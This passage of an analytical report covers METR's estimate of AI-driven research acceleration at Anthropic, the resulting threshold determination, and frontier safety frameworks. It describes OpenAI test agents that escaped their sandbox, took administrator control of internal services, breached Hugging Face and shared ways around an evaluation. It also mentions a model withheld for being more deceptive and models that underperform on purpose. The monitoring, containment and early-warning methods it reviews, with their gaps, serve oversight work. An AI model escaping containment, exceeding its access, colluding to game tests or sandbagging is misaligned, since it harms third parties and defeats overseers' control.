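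These judgements are compatible, because an event can be plausible and still less likely than not. A company can also reach a threshold for faster research before any of its models is likely to cause a catastrophe, which is useful if the threshold is meant to give warning. But Anthropic had used a stricter standard for Claude Opus 4, applying safeguards because it could not rule out a dangerous capability. By that standard, the private figures would have justified a precautionary designation in August.

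### How METR measured the pace

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on the same day as the review. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR carried it out. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They conducted about fifteen interviews and examined data on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data.

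The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. METR dated each model from the day it became available to most Anthropic employees, which put released and unreleased models on the same timeline. It then compared how fast scores rose before and after October 2025. dprkay (2026) reads the recent trend on METR's graph as about 29 points a year (*dprkay's Shortform*). If that is 1.9 times the earlier rate, scores previously rose by about 15 points a year.

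| Analysis | Recent pace as a multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, with models from all developers | 1.4 |
| dprkay, allowing for a one-time jump | 1.63 |

NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR's plainer statement of the main result, that Anthropic made as much benchmark progress in the past year as it did from October 2023 to October 2025.

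The 95% interval leaves out much of the uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of models. METR also had to assume how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed. Under different assumptions, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The data therefore can't establish a doubling or rule one out.

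METR suggested two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4 calculated using all developers' models. The index may have understated how capable Anthropic's earlier models were, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other developers do. If the first explanation is right, Anthropic started from a higher level and has accelerated less than the main result suggests.

#### A jump or a lasting change

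A single large improvement can look like a faster trend. If Anthropic made an unusually good model and then continued at the old pace, its later scores would all be higher, but progress would not have accelerated. thezvi acknowledges that someone looking only at the public models could argue that there was one jump with Mythos and no other change.

The unreleased models make a jump alone a less likely explanation. METR studied three recent ones, Models 2, 3 and 4, whose training ended between July and October. According to thezvi, including the recent internal models raised the estimate to about 1.9, from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic system card. dprkay, who redrew the graph with an AI model's help, agrees that a jump alone does not fit. But a jump followed by a pace 1.63 times the old one fits quite well, and would leave Anthropic short of a doubling.

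#### Benchmarks and real work

METR limits its conclusion to "well-specified tasks", which have clear instructions and results that someone can grade. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour such tasks and so exaggerate what AI can do in real research. He finds that the length of real internal tasks OpenAI's systems could handle at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly between June and October than popular forecasts implied. Naam uses little data from Anthropic, which he says has published less than OpenAI, so his findings may not apply to Anthropic's systems.

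METR lists the index's focus on checkable tasks among the reasons it might have overestimated the acceleration. Another is that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later increase look larger. But METR saw evidence that some growth rates had recently risen again, and that the index had sometimes understated growth in real-world effects. Most of the METR staff on the project settled on a factor of about two, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3.

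### How much of the speed-up came from AI

A faster pace meets the threshold only if AI plausibly caused a substantial part of the speedup. METR was confident that Anthropic had not simply increased its training compute more quickly. The remaining explanations include AI assistance, more staff and better research ideas. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

METR concluded that much of the acceleration in late 2025 probably had causes other than AI. By October 2026, it attributed most of the speed-up to AI, perhaps about 80%. Bot Mutiny describes this figure as a guess that METR called substantially uncertain. Interviews and surveys were consistent with AI having doubled the pace, but Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed. Most of the benefit came from people using AI as an assistant, with some signs that AI would go on to contribute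 more independently.

Even if METR's estimates are exactly right, they may not amount to a doubling under the policy. Suppose the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without AI, progress would then have been 1.2 times the old pace, so AI has sped it up by a factor of 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.67. If AI's share of the increase stayed at 80%, the overall pace would have to reach about 2.7 times the old one to be double what it would have been without AI. That is within the range METR would not find surprising, but above its central estimate.

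The policy also compares the current pace with the fastest extended progress before AI contributed significantly. In August, Anthropic was fairly confident that its speed-up in 2025 had come from factors other than AI. If that faster period belongs in the baseline, the current pace has to be higher to count as double.

Some people close to the work nevertheless think Anthropic has crossed the threshold. thezvi quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who reached this conclusion after reading her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy. The researchers who leaned the other way were judging the situation as of 15 July, before two more internal models finished training, so the two views don't necessarily conflict.

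The policy also requires that further acceleration seem likely. METR found no evidence of a significant bottleneck over the next twelve months in algorithms, data, or compute for training and experiments. It was not confident in this, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information.

### What readers could not check

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published version, and METR says Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence it had found most informative. This included intermediate measures of progress, estimates of improvements in algorithms, details of bottlenecks, and forecasts for future models. METR could still publish its main conclusions and tell readers when an important finding depended on redacted material.

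Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its responsible scaling officer, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR was studying.

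This is a good reason to withhold the methods behind the speed-up, but a weaker one to withhold a forecast of its size. A competitor could copy a new training technique, but would learn little from knowing that Anthropic expected its pace to reach, say, 2.3 times the baseline by March. Publishing the forecast would also let outsiders check it later.

The assessment had other limits. METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to test the unreleased models. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information it considered too sensitive to share even with METR. Midway through the project, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion on the subject. METR disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that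 person's work. It also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

METR concluded that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. Its assessment is still better evidence than Anthropic's word alone, because METR saw the private figures and was willing to criticise the public ones.

### Three filings and a system card

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while METR finished its work. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which informs investors about the company and its risks, dates from 26 October. Anthropic amended it on 2 and 10 November. Zinner compared how Anthropic described the threshold to investors in the three versions.

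In the original, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had happened before. It also wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, although it had not designated any current model as exceeding it.

On 10 November, Anthropic removed the sentence about current models and wrote that it had determined that the threshold was met. It based this on the models it expected to build and on "our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed in current models. The company was still assessing the data and the implications of the determination. By 12 November, Zinner had found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

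Anthropic had described the threshold as possibly imminent three days before METR published its findings, and it had known much of the evidence for longer. So although METR published between the two amendments, its findings may not have changed the company's mind. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1*, an analysis of the filings' financial disclosures, notes that companies revise such documents for several reasons, including questions from regulators, new developments and management's own choices. The edits alone don't show which reason applied.

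#### Why the two verdicts can both be true

Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) dates the release of Claude Mythos 5.2 to 9 November, the day before the second amendment. In the model's system card, as Zinner quotes it, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Anthropic also considered the model far from able to replace all the company's researchers.

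The system card covers one model, while the filing covers the company's overall progress and the models it expects to build. Suppose that AI has sped up Anthropic's research by a factor of 1.8, and that the company expects its next models to raise this to 2.2. The company could truthfully write that Mythos 5.2 has not doubled the pace of its research and that it expects a doubling. Because the policy counts an expected doubling, the company would have reached the threshold.

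The two documents could still mislead someone who read only one of them. A customer who read the system card would learn that the latest model had not reached the threshold, while an investor who read the filing would learn that the company had. Anthropic promised in the card to share more information soon on overall acceleration, but it did not disclose its determination until a day later.

### Why Anthropic acted on a forecast

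Anthropic told investors that much of its evidence "is derived from lagging indicators". A benchmark score measures a model after researchers have built it. By the time several scores show that progress has sped up, the research behind those models is finished, and the company may already be using them to build the next ones.

If progress on the index doubled from about 15 to 29 points a year, a model finished one month later would be only about 1.2 points above the old trend, and one finished after six months would be about 7 points above it. Testers might need much of those six months to distinguish a lasting acceleration from a lucky model or a one-time jump. By then, the company would have made as much progress as it used to make in a year. A rule that waited for a clear trend would therefore allow the largest delay when progress was fastest.

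Forecasts avoid this delay, but they are harder to check. Anthropic did not specify which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. METR could examine the scores of existing models and disagree with the company's interpretation. Outsiders have no comparable evidence for challenging the November determination, because the redactions cover the forecasts for future models.

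This matters less for a decision to add safeguards than for a decision to remove them. If Anthropic's forecast is wrong, the company has prepared for an acceleration that arrives later or not at all. The greater danger is that a company could delay its preparations after concluding from an equally private forecast that a doubling is unlikely.

### What followed the determination

Anthropic's policy already contained plans for this stage when the company declared the threshold met. The company intends to record critical AI development work and use AI to search the records for security threats and for worrying behaviour by employees or AI systems, which it calls "eyes on everything". Zinner links this to a warning in the filing that, as Claude speeds up research, parts of the process may become hard for people to understand and control.

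Anthropic also plans security research and systematic tests of its models' alignment, partly by examining their internal workings. It wants its own testers to become better at finding ways around its safeguards than all its bug-bounty participants combined. Its risk reports are meant to describe its progress, subject to outside review.

These are mostly aims, so the determination did not automatically impose a specific new safeguard, unlike the ASL-3 decision for Claude Opus 4. Five days before the declaration, McCandlish promised a report "in the coming weeks" with Anthropic's analysis of its pace, its position under the policy, and new steps on safety and security.

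Later in November, Anthropic postponed training its next model until January. the-geek.ru's *Создатели Claude отложили обучение новой нейросети из-за опасений за безопасность* reports that the company wanted to better protect the model's weights from theft and improve its control over the model's behaviour. Amodei was willing to extend the delay if the protections were not ready. He described the delay as preventive and unrelated to any particular incident or vulnerability.

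Anthropic also introduced an experimental rule that, for the first 14 days after it trains a new frontier model, it will not use that model for research aimed at building more powerful ones. Safety research is exempt. The rule gives testers time to examine a model before it helps build its successor, although capabilities research can continue with older models. The reported reasons for the delay and the 14-day rule did not include the threshold, so it is unclear whether Anthropic would have adopted them without the determination.

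## Incidents involving models that had not reached the top threshold

Anthropic's 14-day rule limits how the company uses a new model before its testers have examined it. In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems at an even earlier stage, during testing. OpenAI had not rated either model Critical, the only level at which its framework requires safeguards during development as well as before release.

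### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes a routine test of hacking ability. OpenAI ran the test on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells, and on a research model of similar scale, which it had trained to be highly persistent and never planned to release. The models worked as agents, which can run code and use other tools over many steps. They ran in a sandbox, an environment that should have had no internet access.

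The agents first reached the internet on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of the systems that run Hugging Face's service, looking for answers to the test. They obtained passwords, keys, private code and a limited amount of other data. The research model did most of this. Hugging Face made the break-in public on 16 July. OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity in its own systems until 19 July, and it linked that activity to the break-in a day later. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

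### What the framework required during a test

OpenAI does not give a capability level for either model in its account. Neither was Critical, since Astra became the first model with that designation in September. GPT-5.6 Sol was probably High in cybersecurity, because OpenAI had treated earlier models as High since February and the commercial version had safeguards against hacking. It is unclear whether the research model had been assigned a level.

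OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that a system that reaches the High threshold must have sufficient safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, while one that reaches Critical must also have them during development. A model at High that was still being tested therefore didn't need the protections against dangerous use that it would need once deployed.

Several of those protections were missing in July. OpenAI's products have standing instructions for models to stay within bounds and filters that block dangerous hacking requests. Customers can also have a second model review risky actions before they happen. OpenAI deliberately left out the filters because they would have hidden the ability it wanted to measure. It later found that the filters and the reviewing model would have flagged much of what the agents did. In preliminary experiments, using the commercial software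 and instructions made models over 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task.

OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* (2026) reports that they were not active in these tests. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated its monitoring on internal use and frontier training runs, which it considered the riskiest. That left the sandbox and ordinary security alerts to contain the agents.

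#### Whether the models were already Critical

Outside experts told Fortune (2026) that the models might have met the Critical standard. OpenAI did not answer the magazine's questions about this. One expert pointed out that the wording is open to dispute. The threshold requires a model to find unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and it is unclear whether the flaws in this attack included the most severe kind.

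A month later, OpenAI described the incident in terms close to its definition of Critical, which concerns unaided attacks on hardened systems. OpenAI wrote that the agents had found new flaws and that the incident showed agents could "successfully attack hardened production environments". But the agents also benefited from other people's security lapses and shared their discoveries with each other, so the attack doesn't show what one agent could have done alone. OpenAI's definition leaves open whether the combined ability of many copies counts.

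OpenAI had promised in its first public statement to review the incident under its framework. In August, it announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, and described this as separate from the breach. Yet on 19 July, agents running on another internal model, from the same family as Astra but with different later training, had gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research systems. The company's technical report does not connect that episode with its doubts about Astra.

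### Warnings before the breach

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping from their test environments. By 26 May, agents in training had found a way onto the internet, and an internal team noticed some of this unauthorised access around that time.

On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to the hacking test. The on-call team advised that the run did not need to stop. After an outage on 4 July, staff found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. Staff took the service offline, rebuilt it with tighter restrictions and resumed the tests on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again the next day.

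None of these warnings was a score on a capability test. In August OpenAI was still developing rules on which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate and how they should respond. It conceded that, in hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

### What OpenAI changed

In August OpenAI began requiring monitoring of evaluations and reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful behaviour) whenever a model has tools and is at least as capable as Sol. Staff who receive a highest-priority alert have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and are expected to pause the run if they can't. This makes pausing the default, whereas on 27 June staff let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it.

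The monitoring requirement in effect sets a new capability threshold at the level of a model already on sale. OpenAI can apply it before testing a new model by assuming that a successor to Sol will be at least as capable.

Further rules followed in the autumn. *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, describes guidelines from 29 September that covered only reinforcement learning and treated safety cases as a goal. By November, every research job in which a model acts as an agent needed an approved safety case, according to Raj's *Stopped in 35 secs* (2026).

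On 18 November OpenAI reported that its monitoring covered all internal deployments that use tools. The company now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and another before public release. It also trains frontier models without live internet access, and has its strongest models try to break out of sandboxes to find weaknesses.

Diario TI reports that these safeguards produce too many false alarms for OpenAI to page staff at any hour for every kind of work. Only alerts from frontier training can page staff at night. Other alerts wait until working hours, and OpenAI has turned off paging for employees' use of its programming tool, Codex.

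### Replaying the breach with the new monitors

OpenAI tested the new monitors on its records of the July incident. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox. That was more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face in the original incident.

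OpenAI ran this test itself and has not published detection rates or any independent validation. It knew what had happened when it improved the monitors, so the replay shows that they can catch this attack but not how often they would catch an unfamiliar one.

The replay's starting point also matters. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents first reached the internet just after midnight on 8 July, more than three days before they first obtained data from Hugging Face's systems. The 30-hour figure fits better with a later escape, on the night of 9 July. If OpenAI measured from that escape, the published result doesn't show whether the monitors would have caught the first one.

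A later incident is a better test of the monitors because OpenAI had not prepared for it. In September, a model in training reached the internet through a gap in its sandbox. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* reports that the monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later. But the run did not stop automatically as expected. Staff were unsure whether to stop it and ended it by hand two and a half hours later. ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026) reports that OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

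If the replay is accurate, a delay of two and a half hours in July would still have left more than 27 hours before the breach. A faster attack would have left less time. In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central system that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. It would not have helped on 27 June, because staff saw the alert and let the run continue.

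### A model that fell short on behaviour

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems* reports that it cancelled the launch in September, reportedly because the model was more deceptive than its predecessors in internal tests. In November, OpenAI said it was holding the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards, which suggests that the company may still release it.

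This is a safety floor in use. A capability threshold alone would probably not have stopped the release, because OpenAI had already released GPT-6 Astra with safeguards after designating it Critical. Two models that are equally good at hacking would get the same result on a test of hacking ability, even if one exceeds its instructions in 1 of every 10,000 tasks and the other in 1 of every 100. The second would be much more dangerous to leave unsupervised.

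Neither OpenAI nor Engadget gives the minimum standard or the model's score, so outsiders can't tell how far short it fell.

### Anthropic's test incidents

Anthropic found evidence that its models had also breached real systems during evaluations, Axios reports. It disclosed this in July, after OpenAI's announcement. Three companies were affected, according to a headline in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*.

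Anthropic defines its thresholds differently from OpenAI, so the wording of OpenAI's Critical level can't explain the failures at both companies. The timing suggests that companies may learn of such breaches only when they have a reason to look. A developer that has reported no breaches may have contained its models well or may not have searched its records.

### Whether the thresholds or the sandbox failed

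One explanation for the Hugging Face breach is that OpenAI's thresholds were too high or measured the wrong thing. Models that OpenAI had not placed at Critical carried out what it calls the first known unauthorised attack by a group of AI agents. OpenAI's hacking tests measure whether a model can attack a system when asked, but nobody asked these agents to attack Hugging Face. The breach also depended on their tendency to go outside the task to get answers, and OpenAI found that such behaviour had increased during training.

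The test's design seems to have encouraged agents to look for ways around it. Its 898 tasks included 198 (22%) that no model had ever solved, some of which may have been impossible. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other while looking for ways around the test. Agents were also more likely to join these discussions the longer they worked. A score that counts only solved tasks would not show most of this behavior.

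*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes failures that the company's pre-release evaluations had missed. OpenAI noticed them when employees used a model trained for long tasks. It paused access, wrote new evaluations based on the failures and added monitoring before it restored limited use.

The other explanation is that the thresholds were sound and ordinary containment failed. OpenAI's High level is mainly meant to stop people from misusing a released model, and no customer was involved in the breach. Staff had seen agents outside the sandbox in May, and restarted the tests two days after discovering that agents had taken over an internal service. If they had kept the tests offline until they understood what had happened, they would probably have prevented this breach without changing any threshold. The incidents at Anthropic support this explanation,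 because they too happened during testing.

The strength of a sandbox depends on what its designers expect a model to be able to do. OpenAI writes that it balanced security against usefulness according to its understanding of the threat at the time. A lower capability threshold might have required a stronger sandbox, but only once OpenAI knew that a model had reached it. OpenAI would normally learn this by running the test, too late to strengthen the sandbox for that test. Developers therefore need to base containment for a new model's first evaluation on a forecast from earlier models, or on the assumption that the model is dangerous.

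OpenAI had grounds for such a forecast before 8 July, because its agents had already taken over part of its research infrastructure. Poor containment and a slow response best explain this breach, but the framework made them more likely by not requiring safeguards during development until a model reached Critical, however strong the evidence that a model below that level could escape containment. Lowering the Critical threshold would have helped only if OpenAI had also applied the safeguards before testing was complete.

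### The missing count of uneventful runs

Incident reports show that a failure is possible, but not how often it happens. To calculate a rate, outsiders would need to know how many similar runs ended without trouble. The July breach could have been one serious failure in 10,000 runs or one in 10 million.

The difference affects which safeguards are worth having. Suppose, using invented figures, that monitoring costs $100 per run and prevents 80% of breaches, and that a breach does $50 million of damage. Monitoring then pays for itself if more than one run in 400,000 would otherwise lead to a breach. It is clearly worthwhile if the rate is one in 10,000, but at one in 10 million it costs about 25 times as much as the damage it prevents. A company might still want monitoring at that lower rate if some breaches could do much more than $50 million of damage.

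Comparing the risk from High and Critical models requires knowing how many times each was run. If High models cause most incidents, they may be more dangerous than developers assumed, or developers may run them more often. Removing safeguards for a test also complicates the comparison, because a High model without filters may do more harm than a Critical model with them.

Outside investigators have not established how common such incidents are. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two of its employees and a Redwood Research employee spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying the Hugging Face incident. They could examine how the agents reasoned and worked together, but only in that one incident.

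OpenAI may now have the data to calculate a rate, because every research job that uses a model must register with Control Room before it starts. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* reports that the company has not published how many jobs it has stopped or how many of those stops were false alarms.

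## Building early-warning triggers from partial signals

In the weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, staff saw several signs of trouble but had no settled rules for responding to them. An early-warning trigger is a rule for acting on incomplete evidence that a model is close to a dangerous capability. To build one, a company chooses which signals to watch, sets the level at which they raise an alert, decides how it will respond, and reviews the false alarms afterwards.

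### Choosing the signals

Signals that arrive early tend to be less reliable than those that arrive late.

| Signal | When it can warn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts from past models | Before training starts | Miss sudden jumps |
| Cheap automated tests | During training, or within days of its end | Only loosely related to real harm |
| General capability trends | When a new model departs from the usual pattern | Don't identify which danger has grown |
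| Success on parts of a dangerous task | Before a model can do the whole task | The part may not be essential |
| Expert judgement | At any stage | Varies with the choice of experts |
| Usage monitoring | After release | Misses users who hide what they are doing |
| Incidents | After a failure | Often too late to prevent the first harm |

The Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers run tests that need few resources throughout training and have begun to build dashboards that show the results in real time. One such test measures how well the model predicts scientific text, and testers can run it before the model is ready for ordinary benchmarks. Nobody can reliably say how much real-world ability a given gain on a benchmark represents, but a large departure from the pattern of earlier models is a reason to look closer. An unexpectedly low score is also a reason to look closer, because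 the test may be faulty or the model may be underperforming on purpose.

Success on part of a task is more closely related to the danger. Pistillo recommends that companies test for "precursory capabilities", smaller skills that a model must have before it can do the dangerous thing. If a skill is essential, a model can't have the larger capability without it, so acquiring the skill brings the model a step closer.

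It is hard to know which skills are essential. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a model that can't devise a new biological threat might still help an attacker in ways nobody tested. An attacker could also combine two models, one good at ideas and the other at carrying them out, even though each would fail a capability test on its own. Pistillo wants standards bodies to agree on a list of precursory capabilities. He acknowledges that experts may disagree about what belongs on it and that an international standard usually takes about three years, so he suggests that companies start with the skills they already agree on.

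Some useful signals are not specific to any one model. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, recommend watching for increased criminal use of language models and for better tools that people can attach to them. Either could make a model more dangerous months after it passed its tests.

#### Tripwires and the hardest feasible test

A company also has to know what its signals should warn about. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) uses "tripwire" to mean a capability that should trigger strong and possibly costly safeguards. Karnofsky looks for capabilities that might emerge relatively soon, have a plausible path to harm, and would be hard to make safe. They should also carry at least a nontrivial chance of more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion. His six candidates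 cover weapons advice for amateurs, help for state weapons programmes, much cheaper persuasion, stronger state cyber operations, faster discovery or use of software flaws, and automated AI research.

Karnofsky pairs each tripwire with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could run in practice. For weapons advice, a model might have to guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. Testers can then design easier-to-run tests of skills the limit eval requires. A model that fails those would probably fail the limit eval too.

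Tests that are easy to run stop being reassuring once models pass them. If a developer has no harder test ready, it can't tell whether the new model is slightly or far more capable than the last model it cleared. Karnofsky argues that if a model passes even the limit eval, the developer should assume a strong possibility that the model has the tripwire capability, because no practical test remains that could show otherwise.

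### Setting the alert threshold

Google DeepMind uses test results, expert assessments and other information to set an alert threshold for each of its critical capability levels. It sets each threshold low enough to warn that a model may reach the critical level before the next full assessment. The company runs a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model outside Google. For later versions, it starts with a lighter check of the model's size, origins and general benchmark scores.

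In a full assessment, Google DeepMind runs tests it calls early-warning evaluations, which measure how close the model is to a critical level. Testers give the model suitable tools and computing time so that the result reflects the systems people are likely to build with it. If the model reaches an alert threshold, the company draws up a response plan, which usually includes applying safeguards.

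An example with invented numbers shows how to size the safety buffer. Suppose a score of 80% on a set of tasks corresponds to the critical level, new models gain 5 points a month, and the developer runs a full assessment every four months. Models would then gain 20 points between assessments, which suggests an alert threshold of 60%.

That would leave almost no time to prepare, because a model that scored 59% would raise no alert, and four months later its successor would score 79%, about six days short of the critical level. If safeguards take two months to build, the buffer has to cover six months of progress, or 30 points, so the alert threshold should be 50%. In the worst case, a model at 49% is followed by one at 69%, which still leaves just over two months to build the safeguards. The developer would need a wider buffer to allow for weak elicitation, as in the earlier example with 40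 hacking tasks.

Google DeepMind's definition of an alert threshold mentions only the time until the next assessment. A developer that follows it literally could get its warning on time and still have no safeguards ready.

### Buffers in compute, time and risk

#### Anthropic's 2023 buffer

Under its first policy, Anthropic wanted a buffer: its tests should give warning while a model was still at least a factor of six in effective compute below the dangerous level. *Anthropic reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* describes the policy's testing schedule. Anthropic tested a model before release, or partway through training, if the model had four times the compute of the last one tested. It also retested its most capable model every three months, because better fine-tuning could improve a model without a new training run.

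A sixfold buffer is wide enough if models are tested at every fourfold increase in compute. When a model falls just short of the warning level, a successor with four times the compute should still fall short of the dangerous level, which would take six times the compute. Anthropic also counted a capability as present if a developer could bring it out with extra work costing less than 1% of the model's training cost, so a model that needed only a little fine-tuning to reach the dangerous level was treated as having reached it.

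A buffer measured in compute lasts less time when progress speeds up. Anthropic's current policy gives an example of normal progress in which effective compute grows ninefold in a year. At that rate, a sixfold buffer lasts nearly ten months. If the pace doubles, it lasts about five, and a company that tests only every six months could miss the whole interval between the warning and the danger. Testing at every fourfold increase in effective compute would still work, because at the doubled pace that increase would take less than four months.

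The buffer approach depended on predicting what a model with six times the compute could do, and Anthropic found it could not predict this confidently. Its 2026 policy relies mainly on regular Risk Reports and, for AI research, also counts progress that the company expects but has not yet seen. Anthropic writes that it may be sensible to add earlier thresholds that are easier to measure and trigger "less demanding versions" of the same safeguards. These would restore some of the early warning the buffer was supposed to provide.

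#### METR's template

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a policy template for developers behind the frontier, uses both compute and time. A company starts with two sets of cheap tests, one for general ability and one for biology, hacking and AI research. The second set has "pre-hazard thresholds" well below the scores of human experts and leading models. In biology, for example, the company would set its threshold well below the 79% that human experts scored on a test about laboratory protocols.

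If a model reaches any of these thresholds, or if the company has trained it specifically on chemical or biological data, stricter rules take effect immediately. The company must then run a full evaluation and repeat it whenever effective compute has grown fourfold, and at least every six months. Before training a larger model, the company must argue in writing that the next increase won't take the model past a hazardous level without the necessary safeguards, and a third party must approve the argument.

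The thresholds are the part of the template that can most easily become outdated, because METR suggests setting them below the level of the best models of early 2024. METR also warns that the stricter rules may not be adequate for companies at the frontier.

#### A buffer in units of risk

*Responsible Scaling*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, tentatively suggests a much wider gap, with a company's lower safety level set at a hundredth of the risk of the next one. If the upper level began at a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of catastrophe without safeguards, the lower would begin at 1 in a million. This has the advantage of tying the gap directly to harm, but a company that can't measure either probability can't tell whether its tests leave the right gap.

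### Combining several signals

Several weak signals can together provide strong evidence if they are independent. A signal's strength is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often it appears in models that have the capability than in models that lack it. If a test raises an alert for 60% of models with the capability and 20% of models without it, its ratio is 3.

Suppose a developer starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that a new model has a dangerous capability, so the odds are 1 to 9. A cheap biology test then raises an alert, with a ratio of 3. The model also completes one part of the dangerous task, with a ratio of 2, and a panel of experts is worried, with a ratio of 2.5. If the three signals are independent, the developer multiplies the ratios:

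1/9 × 3 × 2 × 2.5 = 15/9.

Odds of 15 to 9 correspond to a probability of 62.5%.

But the experts may have formed their view by reading the biology score, and the test on part of the task may have used the same questions as the biology test. If the last two signals only repeat the first, they add no evidence, so the odds are 3 to 9 and the probability is 25%. Before multiplying, the developer should therefore ask for each expert's opinion without showing them the test result, and check whether the tests share questions.

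The developer also has to count reassuring results. If a careful laboratory trial finds little benefit from using the model, and this result is only 0.4 times as likely for a dangerous model as for a harmless one, the estimated probability that the model is dangerous falls from 62.5% to 40%. The developer will overestimate the danger if it counts only the alarms, or underestimate it if it keeps looking for reassurance.

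These ratios are hard to estimate because few models have a confirmed dangerous capability. Many developers will find it easier to count the signals that have gone off. The table shows what happens with three independent signals if each detects 70% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones.

| Rule for raising an alert | Dangerous models detected | Harmless models flagged |
|---|---|---|
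| Any one signal | 97% | 27% |
| At least two signals | 78% | 3% |
| All three signals | 34% | 0.1% |

METR's template follows the first rule, since a model has to stay below every threshold. OpenAI used the third for GPT-5.3-Codex, which it treated as High in cybersecurity only after the model had passed all three warning tests. Requiring all three makes sense if each test measures a skill that is essential to an attack. Even then, a single test that underestimates the model can clear it by mistake.

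### Fixing the response

An alert is of little use unless the company has already decided how to respond to it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* describes a company that promised "rigorous security protocols" for models with frontier capabilities but didn't define "rigorous" or specify which protections each level required. The reviewers gave the company 25% on this point.

Campos and colleagues want companies to set thresholds in pairs. A key risk indicator measures danger, usually through the model's capabilities, and a key control indicator measures how well the safeguards work. In their invented example, a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, needs level 3 security on RAND's scale to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1%. The tolerable risk and the score together determine the required security, and if the company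 can't provide it, development stops.

Campos and colleagues suggest choosing the score by surveying experts in several rounds. The experts might decide which hacking task a model would have to complete before it raised a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large US company by 10 percentage points. The researchers concede that linking scores to risk this way is still difficult.

#### Graded responses

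A company can begin with measures that require few resources and are easy to reverse, rather than ignoring an alert or stopping work.

| Strength of the signal | Response |
|---|---|
| One automated score far above or below the expected range | Retest with better elicitation |
| A repeated alert, or success on an essential part of the task | Full assessment and outside review |
| Several independent signals | Monitoring, tighter security and access only for essential staff |
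| Capability still not ruled out after a full assessment | Release only with full safeguards, or only to vetted users |
| Capability not ruled out and safeguards not ready | Pause |

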